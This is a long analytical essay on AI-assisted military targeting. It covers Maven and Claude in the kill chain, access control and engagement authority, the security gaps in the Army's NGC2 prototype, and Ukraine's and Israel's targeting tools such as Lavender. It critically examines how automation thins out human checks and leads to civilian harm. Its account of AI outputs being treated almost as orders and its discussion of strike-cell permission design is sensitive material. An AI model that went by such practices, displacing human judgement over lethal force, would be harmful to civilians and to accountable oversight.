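In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the pairing step uses criteria such as time to strike, distance and fuel. These matter to an officer whose target may drive away, but none of them measures the risk to people nearby. The platform also displays civilian populations, according to CSIS, and the real ranking may use more criteria than the demonstrations do. If it does not, the weapon that can arrive soonest ranks first, and users must notice for themselves when a slower aircraft carries a smaller bomb that might endanger fewer bystanders.

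The two accounts differ most on approval. Probasco describes software that lets the chain of command approve a request before a strike. CSIS, drawing on the public demonstrations, writes that once a user has selected a weapon, "the user can order the strike". Both may be accurate, because the user in the demonstration could be a commander's delegate or already have approval. But "can order" describes a user permission, and neither account names the post that must hold engagement authority.

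People may have even less to do in transmission. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, based on conversations with Palantir representatives in May 2026, Rozouvan reports for the defence publisher Janes that Palantir can automate parts of the process so that, once a person approves a target, the software makes the remaining connections from sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on through a phone or tablet. In the warehouse strike described earlier, a controller and a pilot could still notice the buses after the commander had approved the attack, but each connection that is automated removes a person who might have noticed them.

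### Fort Liberty and Scarlet Dragon

In the summer of 2020, soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps at Fort Liberty, an Army base in North Carolina, studied satellite images that a program had already scanned. The program had proposed a target, a decommissioned tank, and the soldiers confirmed it. According to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), the system then sent a message instructing a HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher, to fire, and the rocket destroyed the tank. Confirming that an object is a tank is different from ordering an attack on it, though the difference hardly mattered here because the tank was decommissioned.

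This was probably part of the corps' first experiment with the platform, in August 2020. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) says the experiment "did not go especially well". Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the work for the corps' artillery, said that test showed "the art of the possible". One destroyed tank is evidence that the connections worked at least once, but it does not show how often they worked.

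The corps refined the system in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began with simple simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Developers worked in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises, and company engineers sat beside the soldiers to teach them the software and collect complaints. Other services and NATO members later took part. Ahead of one live-fire experiment that linked fighter jets, rocket launchers and commercial satellites, O'Callaghan told Breaking Defense that the AI was "ready to fight tonight". The soldiers were more skeptical, and some disabled algorithms when they noticed that accuracy had dropped, which required them to know what a correct answer looked like.

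Probasco reports the best-known result, that the corps's targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of a cell supported by more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise in June 2023. The study covers how the military built the system and deliberately leaves out operational details. It does not define "performance" or publish times, hit rates or numbers of wrong targets, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison.

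Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date the achievement to 2022 and attribute the analysis to the Johns Hopkins laboratory and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where Probasco works. The laboratory knows the system well, but it was not wholly independent, because it was one of the organisations that Cukor had brought in to develop a Maven display.

The comparison is plausible as a claim about labour, because much targeting work consists of copying coordinates and chasing files, which software does well. But the 2003 cell worked in a war against people who moved and hid among civilians, while the corps aimed at practice targets. The 2,000 may also include people whose counterparts in the exercises worked elsewhere, such as staff at the companies that trained the models. And a practice range has no civilians in nearby buildings, so matching the older cell's output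 there doesn't show how often the newer cell would fail to notice them.

Army leaders hope to use the platform to make a thousand "high-quality decisions" an hour to choose or reject targets. A single commander making them all would have 3.6 seconds for each. If the cell's 20 members shared the work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision, but all of them, including the most junior, would need the authority to decide.

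### What language models added

Image-recognition models find objects in pictures. Large language models can answer an analyst's questions in ordinary English, search through reports and draft possible courses of action. Sean Batir, a former Maven chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can also look for patterns over time in thousands of detections. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's Claude model to classified networks, and Claude has powered the platform's language functions since then, according to CSIS. Users can ask questions about documents they have uploaded, set up assistants with access to their organisation's data, and build new functions without writing code.

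Such models affect steps in which image recognition played little part. In an NPR interview archived by Stealth Edit Watch, Manson said that Claude can help with "everything short of sign-off", including pairing weapons with targets. The person who signs may therefore receive a target description, a proposed weapon and a plan that all came partly from the same model. These can agree because they share a mistake, much as several officers on the Vincennes agreed because they had heard the same mistaken report.

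Manson also told GZERO Media (2026) that the platform could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. These figures match an unnamed official's estimate in her book that language models made targeting five times faster, but they may well be derived from it. It is also unclear what "process" covers. If it means preparing a target for approval, 5,000 a day is one every 17 seconds around the clock. Manson warned that, at this pace, the ability to cross-check was eroding.

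Checking text is also slower than checking an image. An analyst can look at a yellow box and see that it surrounds a bus. But if a model condenses twelve reports into "militia uses the building", and one of them says that the militia left in March, the analyst can discover the error only by reading the reports, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Whether Maven is a weapon

Palantir's officials deny that Maven is a weapon. They argue that a person who clicks a button to send coordinates to a fighter jet has not released a munition. Manson asked General Christopher Donahue, who had commanded the 18th Airborne Corps when it supported Ukraine, whether Maven was a weapons system. He replied, "Oh, absolutely," and added that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated," according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site that relayed her WIRED article. Probasco, a former Navy officer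 who once had authority to launch Tomahawk cruise missiles, agreed that Maven was a weapons system. Other targeting specialists disagreed, though they conceded that people had "unofficially" used it for targeting.

The label matters because the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, including its training requirement, covers Maven only if officials treat it as part of a weapon system. More than five years after Maven entered use, it had no formal training programme, and the Army began to include it in training only in March 2026. Probasco compared this with older automated weapons, whose operators spent weeks in schools learning how the systems fail before operating them.

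Hvylya writes that the label would also bring stricter rules of engagement. That seems doubtful, since those rules already bind whoever orders the attack, whatever software they use. The label also would not settle who may approve a strike, since the directive sets no rank for that person.

Palantir's argument is strongest when a pilot receives the coordinates, because the software mainly relays information to her and she can still refuse to drop the bomb. It is much weaker when, as Palantir's representatives described to Janes, the software makes every connection after a person has approved the target. The captain's key on the Vincennes did not launch a missile by itself either, but it was still part of the ship's weapon system. Donahue's answer therefore seems right at least where approval on the platform is the last human act before firing. In either case, the Army could train its users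 properly before anyone settles the definition.

### The Airwars study of Somalia

Supporters of the platform also claim that it protects civilians, and a Palantir spokesperson called its technology critical to doing so. In November 2026 Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, published an analysis in which Shabibi tested this claim by comparing alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before December 2017, when Maven's software arrived at Baledogle airbase, with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the figures except those in the last row, which are calculated from the others by division.

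| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The increase in strikes accounts for most of the increase in deaths. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 or so reflect a higher toll per strike. The change in the share of harmful strikes is based on small numbers, roughly nine strikes before and a little over thirty after. A gap of that size would occur by chance roughly one time in four even if the underlying risk had stayed the same.

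The study cannot separate the effect of the software from that of the looser approval rules of 2017. Shabibi names those rules as a factor, along with the shift of approval down the chain of command and greater use of private contractors. The new rules took effect some months before the software was introduced, so the "before" period already includes part of their effect. Separate strike counts for 2017 before and after the rule change might show whether strikes had begun to rise before Maven arrived, but the published totals do not divide the year that way.

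Even a finer count might not fully separate the effects of the two changes, because they can reinforce each other. Suppose a staff finds ten possible targets a month and its rules let it strike four. Better software then lets it find fifteen, and looser rules let it strike eight in every ten. The software alone would raise the monthly total to six strikes and the rules alone would raise it to eight, but together they raise it to twelve. Two of the eight additional strikes occur only because both changes were made.

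December 2017 is also a poor start date for measuring the software's effect, because operators in Somalia disconnected it at first. If they left it unused for months, the "after" figures for those months show the effect of the new rules without Maven.

American forces carried out 219 strikes in Somalia in President Trump's first term, 51 under President Biden and 190 after Trump's return, according to Guardian figures cited in Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟*. Strikes fell by about three-quarters under Biden while Maven's software improved and spread, so the number of strikes seems to have followed presidential policy much more closely than the state of the technology. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* also suggests that policy matters. It reports on an investigation of 884 air operations that linked civilian harm to the rules on authorising strikes. Both findings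 are correlations, and neither source shows whether Maven changed the harm done by an average strike.

The casualty data also have weaknesses. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* states that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism gathered much of the information from before 2019. If one organisation searched local reports more thoroughly than the other, recorded harm could change even if the strikes did not. The same page gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths since 2007 from declared or likely American actions, fewer than the 104 that the study counts in four years. The study presumably includes alleged strikes that the lower figure leaves out. Official figures are no more reliable. The Intercept (2020) reported that in February 2020 US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties in more than a decade, although the command's internal documents recorded allegations of at least 18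 killed or wounded in the first half of 2019.

Shabibi found no evidence that the software reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This is his main conclusion, and it is narrower than his headline suggests. The figures support it and are a fair answer to claims that Maven's early years were a success for civilian protection. They do not show that the software increased harm, or rule out that more people would have been killed under the looser rules without it.

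A better test would compare strikes that relied on the software with strikes that did not, under the same rules and in the same months, but the military may not have the records to do this. In February 2024 an American air strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. An American official named Moore said at the time that the military was using computer vision to identify threats, according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*. The military later accepted that the strike had more likely than not killed two civilians. When Airwars (2026) and The Independent asked about AI's role, a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in a specific strike.

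## User permissions in networked command software, 2019 to 2026

A good log could record whether AI played a part in a particular strike, which accounts handled the target and what each did. Such logs normally accompany access control, the part of a computer system that determines whether an account may open a file, press a button or send a message.

In role-based access control, an administrator creates roles that usually match posts, gives each role permissions and assigns accounts to the roles. This suits an army, where authority also depends on post. A new targeting officer gets the permissions for her post, but when she moves on, she keeps them until someone updates her account.

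Attribute-based access control is more flexible. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014), in a guide for United States federal agencies, define it as a method that checks attributes of the user, the object, the requested action and sometimes the surroundings against a policy. A policy might let an officer open a drone video only if her clearance is high enough, her country is on the list of those allowed to see it, she belongs to the mission that recorded it, and she is at a headquarters in the region. If she leaves the region, she loses access without anyone editing her account. The method works only if every user and every file has accurate labels, and maintaining them during a war takes a lot of work.

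Neither method establishes engagement authority. A commander can grant that authority over the radio, and the grant is valid even if nobody enters it in a computer. The authority may also depend on facts about the target. An attribute rule can include some of these facts, for example by blocking a colonel's approval when the forecast exceeds five civilian casualties. But the software would compare whatever number the staff had entered with the limit, even if that number was wrong. The rule would also have to allow for self-defence.

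### Five posts and six actions

The permissions below belong to an imaginary strike cell and the rocket battery it directs.

| Post | View | Nominate | Validate | Approve | Transmit | Abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analyst | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Targeting officer | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Strike cell commander | Yes | No | No | Up to five expected casualties | No | Yes |
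| Fires officer | Yes | No | No | No | Approved targets only | Yes |
| Battery commander | Own fire missions only | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Nominating a target means proposing it. Validating it means confirming from the evidence that it is what the nominator claims and that the rules allow an attack, which is a broader check than accepting a label in Maven. Approving it means exercising engagement authority. The fires officer then transmits the order to the battery, and anyone can abort until the rocket leaves the launcher.

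No post can take more than one of the steps from nomination to transmission, so an order is meant to require four people before it reaches the battery. This extends the two-person rule for nuclear weapons along the kill chain. The table alone cannot ensure this, because one person may hold two posts. If the targeting officer stands in for the commander overnight, she could approve a target she had validated herself. The software therefore has to compare the accounts used on each target and stop anyone from taking a second step.

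Everyone can abort because a mistaken abort usually results only in a missed target. The harm can be greater when troops under fire are waiting for the rockets, and a careless or hostile user could stop the launch from a single account.

If a targeting officer leaves her account open when she goes to eat, an analyst could use it to validate his own nomination. The log would show two accounts, although only one person had looked at the target. Awkward logins encourage account sharing. In Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), Major General Patrick Ellis, whose division was testing new command software, described an early version that made soldiers repeatedly type long passwords in combat gloves inside moving vehicles. Commanders pushed the vendors to let soldiers log in once, with other security controls running in the background. That removes a reason to share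 accounts, but anyone who picks up an unlocked tablet may be able to act as the logged-in user unless the background controls detect the change.

A permission in the software can also outlast the authority behind it. Suppose a general lets the colonel who commands the cell approve strikes until an offensive ends on Friday, and an administrator enters the permission without an end date. On Saturday the colonel's approve button still works, and she may believe she still has the authority. If the administrator had entered Friday as the end date and the general had then extended the delegation by radio, the colonel would have had the authority but no working button.

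Suppose a general relieves a colonel of command by telephone at 14:00 and her deputy takes over at once, but the administrator does not update their accounts until the next morning. Until then, the colonel's account can still approve strikes, although she no longer has the authority to do so. Her deputy has that authority, but his account lacks the necessary permission. His staff will be tempted to use her login, and if they do, the log will record his decisions as hers.

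A lost connection can keep an abort order from reaching the battery. Say the battery receives an order to hit a lorry park. A minute later, the analyst sees a bus pull in and presses abort, but the battery's link has failed and its commander still sees a valid order. Designers could require headquarters to confirm the order just before launch. That would save the bus, but it would also let an enemy stop the battery from firing by jamming the link. While disconnected, the battery's computer would rely on its last copy of the permissions, which may still list the relieved colonel as commander.

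### Sensors, weapons and approving officers in different commands

The five posts in the table all answer to one general, but in the war the Pentagon is planning for, the people and weapons involved in an attack may belong to several commands. Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or CJADC2, is the Pentagon's concept for connecting the sensors, data and weapons of all the services. It dates from 2019, and the Pentagon extended it to allies in 2023. Officials originally promoted it as a way to connect every sensor to every shooter. In a hypothetical case from Stars and Stripes (2025), Navy ships or Air Force jets detect a target and ground forces strike it.

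Suppose a Navy aircraft finds a missile launcher near a village, and the closest weapon is an Army rocket battery. The naval staff know how the crew identified the launcher, but the land commander controls the battery and may have a lower limit on expected casualties than the naval commander. If authority rests with the weapon's commander, the land commander approves the strike on evidence his staff did not gather. If it rests with the sensor's commander, a naval officer orders an Army battery to fire, possibly exceeding the casualty limit its own superiors have set. A joint force commander can settle this in advance by naming one post to approve strikes on such targets. The software must then apply that decision to accounts in different services, which different administrators probably manage. The software could easily link the launcher to the battery before anyone has decided who may approve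 the strike.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the effort in *Defense Command and Control* in April 2025. A senior Air Force official told the auditors that people now largely regard the idea of connecting every sensor to every shooter as unrealistic and unhelpful. A Pentagon requirements document of October 2024 instead lists twelve functions that connected systems should perform, including managing authorities such as rules of engagement. The Pentagon has therefore recognised that the network must handle permission to act as well as data, though GAO did not assess how well any system does this.

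GAO's main criticism was that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide spending or measure progress. The services and regional commands were building their own systems largely in isolation, and officials at several commands could not explain how their work contributed to the overall effort. Building the systems separately probably makes it harder for one command's software to recognise a delegation recorded in another's.

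Classification rules can deny officers the information they need to judge a strike. Command data tends to be highly classified, and officials told GAO that restrictive labels were hard to remove even when sharing would serve American interests. One such label bars all foreigners, and GAO heard of a database with this label that was critical to cooperation between the United States, Britain and Australia. An Australian officer in a combined headquarters could thus have the authority to approve a strike but no access to some of the evidence for it. Allies also need data-sharing agreements with each other. Unless Australia and Japan have one, the United States cannot put both in the same data-sharing network, even if it has an agreement with each of them.

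The leaders of CJADC2 said that solving such problems was beyond their remit, and officials told the auditors that they knew of nobody else working on several of them. GAO recommended a framework for investment and progress, a way to share lessons from experiments, and a full effort to identify and address the main obstacles. The Pentagon accepted the last two recommendations and partly accepted the first, arguing that its existing process for managing groups of programmes could provide such a framework as it matured.

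US Central Command told GAO that tools from one of the experiments let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours. The 18th Airborne Corps had processed 55 targets a day in support of a real operation, and its officials believed that advanced AI tools could eventually raise this to 5,000. Katrina Manson later gave the same figure for Maven with language models, so hers may have started as this forecast. If a cell organised like the one in the table received 5,000 nominations a day, its members would have to validate, approve and transmit each one, a total of 15,000 actions, or about one every six seconds around the clock.

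Maven has since become a core part of CJADC2. According to CSIS, the deputy defense secretary ordered in March 2026 that it become a formal programme with its own place in the budget. The Pentagon's 2027 request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, a related system for coordinating strikes. Making Maven a formal programme could help commands record permissions more consistently. It could also deepen the Pentagon's dependence on one supplier, a risk that officials from several organisations raised with GAO when discussing AI software for these experiments.

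### The Army memo of September 2025

The Army is building its own network, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), to replace separate systems for jobs such as artillery fire, supply and airspace management. In July 2025 it hired Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller firms for $100 million. On 5 September Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, signed an internal memo on the prototype's security. The memo soon leaked.

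Chiulli wrote that the Army "cannot control who sees what", could not see what users were doing and could not verify that the software was secure, according to a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025). Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or need, and no log tracked their activity. One outside application had 25 severe flaws in its code, and three others had more than 200 each that still needed assessment. Chiulli wanted the Army to treat the system as "very high risk" because an enemy could likely gain lasting access without detection. Pomerleau reported in Breaking Defense's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that the memo also described a rush to add capabilities without oversight.

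In the table's terms, every account had a "yes" in the "view" column. The published extracts do not mention fire orders, but if any of the applications could send them, a clerk could apparently have opened it too, and without a log nobody could have found out afterwards who had used it. This was a practical concern because soldiers were about to fire real guns with the prototype. On 16 September, during the first field test at Fort Carson, Colorado, a howitzer battery of the 4th Infantry Division held a live-fire exercise. Anduril later said that soldiers had fired 26 missions with its software and had done so in seconds, while crews on the older system struggled with delays. It is unclear whether the missing controls were working by the time of the exercise.

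The Army and the contractors said the memo's findings were out of date. Anduril called the memo an old snapshot and said it had dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, described the memo as part of a process for sorting and mitigating security flaws. His defence is reasonable for a prototype, since reviewers are supposed to find its defects before more units receive it.

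Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, said in Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025) that someone had leaked the memo in bad faith, and that "we turned on all of the features that Lattice already had", referring to Anduril's network software. His account supports the claim that the fix was easy, but it also confirms that the initial prototype lacked these features and suggests that the supplier had decided which controls the Army's prototype would start with.

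Army Under Secretary Mike Obadal objected to the memo itself and said its author should have raised the concerns in a conversation. A conversation might have been quicker, but it would have left no record for the next person who has to decide whether the system is safe to use.

Full attribute-based control was still a goal that autumn. In GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*, Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, who is in charge of Army networks, said the Army was implementing it but was still asking how to tag and label data so that its protection would travel with it.

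By August 2026 NGC2 combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Officials told Axios that every application now goes through code scans and risk reviews before soldiers use it. In a recent test, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while staff investigated. These measures address the complaints in the memo about unchecked software and poor visibility. However, this description comes from officials responsible for the system, and it gives less information about whether each account's permissions match its holder's authority.

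About 10,000 soldiers took part when the Army tested the network in the Mojave Desert in July 2026. Soldiers reported overheating hardware and fairly frequent connection problems, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026). Some temporarily lost access to parts of the platform, and others kept whiteboard maps as a backup. Earlier in the year, Army evaluators had found the communications links resilient but had not tested them to the limit. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) reports that they planned further work on how the data layer behaves when links are jammed or unreliable. Those tests matter most for a battery that may never receive an order to abort if its link fails.

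The Army is already extending the system to more units. In June it chose Anduril, with Palantir, to lead the common data layer that all the applications will draw on (Breaking Defense, 2026). The III Armored Corps in Texas was receiving a basic version by September (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). The tentative goal is to equip eleven divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032, but GAO found no detailed schedule or estimate of the full cost. The head of the formation responsible for fielding the system says the timing depends on resources (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*). Some units will therefore probably have to pass orders between old and new systems for years, with permissions recorded in both.

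### Safeguards in the design

Two of the failures in the imaginary strike cell happened because permissions lasted until somebody removed them. An expiring delegation ends unless somebody renews it. The general issues a digitally signed record that lists the post, the area, the casualty limit and the end time. The battery's computer can check the signature without contacting headquarters, and it rejects approvals made after the end time.

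The length of the delegation involves a trade-off. Suppose it lasts 24 hours, the general relieves the commander who holds it at a random moment, and nobody can reach the battery to cancel it. The battery will accept the former commander's approvals for another 12 hours on average. A two-hour delegation cuts the average to one hour, but a battery that is out of contact for three hours will then lose permission to fire except in self-defence.

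A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable. For each entry, the software computes a short code called a hash from the text of the entry and the hash of the one before:

hash of entry *n* = H(text of entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

Here H is a public function for which it is infeasible to find two inputs with the same result. If someone changes a word in entry 40, that entry's hash changes, and so does every later hash. An administrator who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so another command should regularly receive a copy of the latest hash. This protects the entries from later editing, but it cannot show that the analyst was using the targeting officer's account when he made an entry.

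The log's contents matter as much as its integrity. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose logging the model and its version, the prompts, the rules triggered, human interventions and the outcome. With such a log, the military could have told Airwars whether it had used AI in the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. Investigators would also want to know which images the approving officer opened and for how long.

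Wei and Shu also propose automatic escalation, in which the software sends ambiguous or high-risk cases to a more senior reviewer. For example, if the casualty estimate rises from five to ten, the colonel's approve button stops working and the file moves to the general's queue. The general's silence would have to count as refusal, or a busy general would approve strikes by failing to answer. Because casualty thresholds don't catch misidentified targets, doubts about a target's identity should also trigger escalation, such as when reports conflict or images are old. These escalations could overload the senior officer. If one in ten of 5,000 daily targets went to a single general, he would have less than three minutes for each, even working around the clock.

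Wei and Shu also propose that model outputs should not be able to execute themselves. A model would produce its recommendation in a form that the battery's computer cannot accept as an order, and only an authorised person could turn it into one. They want the state to own the software layer that enforces this, so that a supplier's update cannot change who or what may authorise an attack. Luckey's remark about turning on features suggests why this protection matters. Wei and Shu's paper is conceptual and reports no tests. It also does not explain how the proprietary method behind the design works, so it is more useful as a list of requirements than as evidence that the parts would work together.

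AI assistants such as those in Maven make the rule harder to apply. An assistant that worked through the colonel's account might inherit her permission to approve strikes. A safer design would give the assistant its own account, which could view files and perhaps nominate targets. The system would still comply with the rule even if the colonel approved each nomination a second after it appeared. To prevent such quick approvals, designers would have to make her wait or answer a question about the evidence first, and either would reduce the speed for which the Army is buying the software.

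## Levels of approval in Ukraine, Israel and China, 2022 to 2026

An army can also gain speed by letting more junior people approve attacks. Israel reportedly did this within hours of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, when an order allowed mid-ranking officers to approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. Since 2014, Ukrainian volunteers had been writing software that sends a sighting straight to the nearest guns, but this saves little time if the gunners must then wait for approval from a distant headquarters. China's formal command structure tends in the opposite direction, because a commander shares authority with a political officer of equal standing.

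### Ukraine: from a tablet to the nearest guns

After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the volunteer group Army SOS wrote Kropyva, an application for planning and calculating artillery fire. According to Nadibaidze and colleagues, a reconnaissance soldier enters a target's coordinates on an Android tablet, and the application automatically sends them to the nearest battery. By one account, 90 to 95 per cent of Ukrainian gunners use it.

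Another Ukrainian group built GIS Arta, the Geographic Information System of Artillery, which collects enemy locations from satellite, internet and radio sources and shares them in real time. It is unclear whether either program uses AI, and some experts call them traditional software. Journalists have compared both to Uber, but an artillery battery must get permission before firing, unlike a driver collecting a passenger.

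Delta has a broader purpose. It gives commanders a live map, which they combine with other intelligence to decide where to attack. Ukraine's defence ministry created it with NATO partners, and the government formally adopted it in February 2023. Nadibaidze and colleagues found it unclear how often Ukrainian forces used Delta and with what results.

Ukraine also uses Palantir's software, including a tool that combines commercial satellite images, heat-sensor data and drone footage. Palantir's chief executive, Alexander Karp, claimed that the company was responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister of digital transformation, described a more modest role: assembling data on Russian troops that informed military decisions. Fedorov's description is probably safer to rely on, because Karp has a commercial interest in his claim.

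None of these accounts states which post must approve fire. Suppose a drone crew finds a Russian lorry and enters its position in Kropyva. The battery commander may fire as soon as the coordinates arrive if he has engagement authority over military vehicles in that sector, but if a brigade headquarters has kept that authority, the same message is only a request, even though the tablet could look identical. Ukrainian battalions and brigades run much of the fighting from command posts where officers watch live drone video, so approval for ordinary targets is probably given there or at a lower level, while higher headquarters keep control of scarce long-range rockets. This is an inference from how the army fights, and practice may well differ between brigades.

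### Twenty-eight seconds, and the time to decide

The most precise published time is for Griselda, a Ukrainian system that gathers information from satellites, drones, social networks and hacked enemy databases. Fedorov wrote in October 2023 that Griselda delivers information 28 seconds after it appears in the system. This figure covers relaying a report, not firing a weapon. Press reports in 2022 credited GIS Arta with cutting the time to engage a target from about 20 minutes to one, but such a claim means little unless one knows when the timing started and whether it included the time someone took to decide.

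Approving a strike can take longer than relaying the report of the target. In a hypothetical fire mission, the report takes 28 seconds to arrive, a brigade headquarters takes four minutes to approve the mission, and the gun crew takes 90 seconds to load and aim, for a total of just under six minutes. Software that relays the report twice as fast saves 14 seconds. Letting the battery commander decide instead, if he takes 30 seconds, saves three and a half minutes. Once an army has fast software, delegation is therefore the obvious way to save more time. But the brigade may use part of its four minutes to check for friendly troops or civilians near the target, and the battery commander may be unable to make that check.

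Jamming can force an army to delegate the decision to fire. A battery that loses its data link can still take orders by voice radio or field telephone, but more slowly, and its tablet keeps showing the last map it received. If all its links fail, it has to wait or act on earlier orders, as a cut-off Patriot battery does. Russia has built systems for this kind of jamming, including Bylina, which detects enemy radars and radio signals and works out how to jam them. It can reportedly do this without a human operator, though Nadibaidze and colleagues rely partly on Russian state-controlled media for their account of its abilities.

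The problem is worse for a small attack drone, because the pilot steers it by radio until it hits. Some drones now trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect, so the pilot can still see the target and turn the drone away at the last moment. With others, the pilot marks a target and the drone flies the final stretch on its own. A person has selected the target, so the American directive on autonomy in weapons would probably class such a drone as semi-autonomous. But if the link is lost and a civilian then walks up to the target, the pilot cannot abort the strike.

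### Gospel, Lavender and the target bank

The Israeli army had worried about running out of targets long before 2023. In 2019 its chief of staff, Aviv Kochavi, set up a division to produce them faster, and in December 2022 he said the division could identify as many in a month as the army had once found in a year. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call, quotes a 2021 book by the then commander of the intelligence unit 8200, writing as Brigadier General Y.S. He complained of a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets, though a targeting lawyer might answer that approval is supposed to limit how many targets go through.

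The shortage of approved targets soon became a political matter. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, relays an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reported that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, and Halevi replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets.

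Three programs reportedly helped to supply more targets. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings and other structures to attack. Lavender, according to Abraham's sources, estimates on a scale of 1 to 100 how likely each of Gaza's 2.3 million inhabitants is to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group. It learns the characteristics of known members and searches surveillance data for people with similar ones. Where's Daddy tracks people on the target list, apparently through their phones, and alerts the army when they enter their homes.

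Accounts differ on how the programs fit together. The Jerusalem Post, relaying a Washington Post investigation, describes Gospel as an umbrella system that analysts can query and that takes in estimates from Lavender and other algorithms. It reports that a person's Lavender score rose for reasons such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changing address or phone number, or appearing by name in Hamas files. A great many civilians also changed address, because the war drove most of Gaza's people from their homes.

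Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and rough approximations. Tracking a man by his phone, for example, can fail because he may have lent it to someone else.

### Twenty seconds and one error in ten

Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with these tools. They said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. They also said that in the first weeks of the war the army approved the general use of Lavender's lists and did not require officers to examine the intelligence behind each name.

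In the best-known testimony, one of the six said that he personally spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure that the person was male. Later writers, including Nadibaidze and colleagues, sometimes present this as the general practice of military personnel, which goes further than his testimony. Still, checks this short could make such a workload manageable. At 20 seconds each, one officer could go through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts, compared with more than 1,500 shifts at 20 minutes each.

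Such a check could catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but it could not tell a Hamas fighter from a policeman, or from a cousin using a fighter's old phone. Haste was a secondary problem here, since an officer who looks only at a person's sex would miss these errors even if given an hour.

The error rate is better supported, though still not very firmly. According to Abraham's sources, intelligence staff checked samples of Lavender's output by hand for the first two weeks. They stopped checking when a sample was about 90 per cent accurate, and officers began to treat the list almost as an order. If that accuracy had held for all 37,000 people on the list at its peak, about 3,700 would have been wrongly marked.

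That multiplication is unreliable, partly because the published accounts give no sample size. If the staff checked 100 names and found 90 correct, the true rate could plausibly be from about 83 to 94 per cent, while a sample of 1,000 would narrow this to roughly 88 to 92. The result also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. They were presumably comparing Lavender's output with other Israeli intelligence, which contains mistakes of its own.

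The error rate can also change when somebody moves the threshold, the score above which a person counts as a suspect. Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak describe this threshold as adjustable in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview about their legal analysis of Lavender. Suppose the 10,000 people with the highest scores include 500 errors, a rate of 5 per cent. The army then wants more targets, so it lowers the threshold to add another 10,000 people, of whom 3,000 are errors. The error rate for the longer list is 17.5 per cent, but an officer who remembers the original sample will still believe it is 5 per cent. The person who lowers the threshold may have no engagement authority.

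Woodcock and Rehak conclude that Lavender violates the law of war. Their case seems strongest if the officers described the checking accurately, because Article 57 requires verification. A reliable score could reasonably form part of that verification, but it could hardly replace the rest when the army expected one name in ten to be wrong and had analysts who could have looked further.

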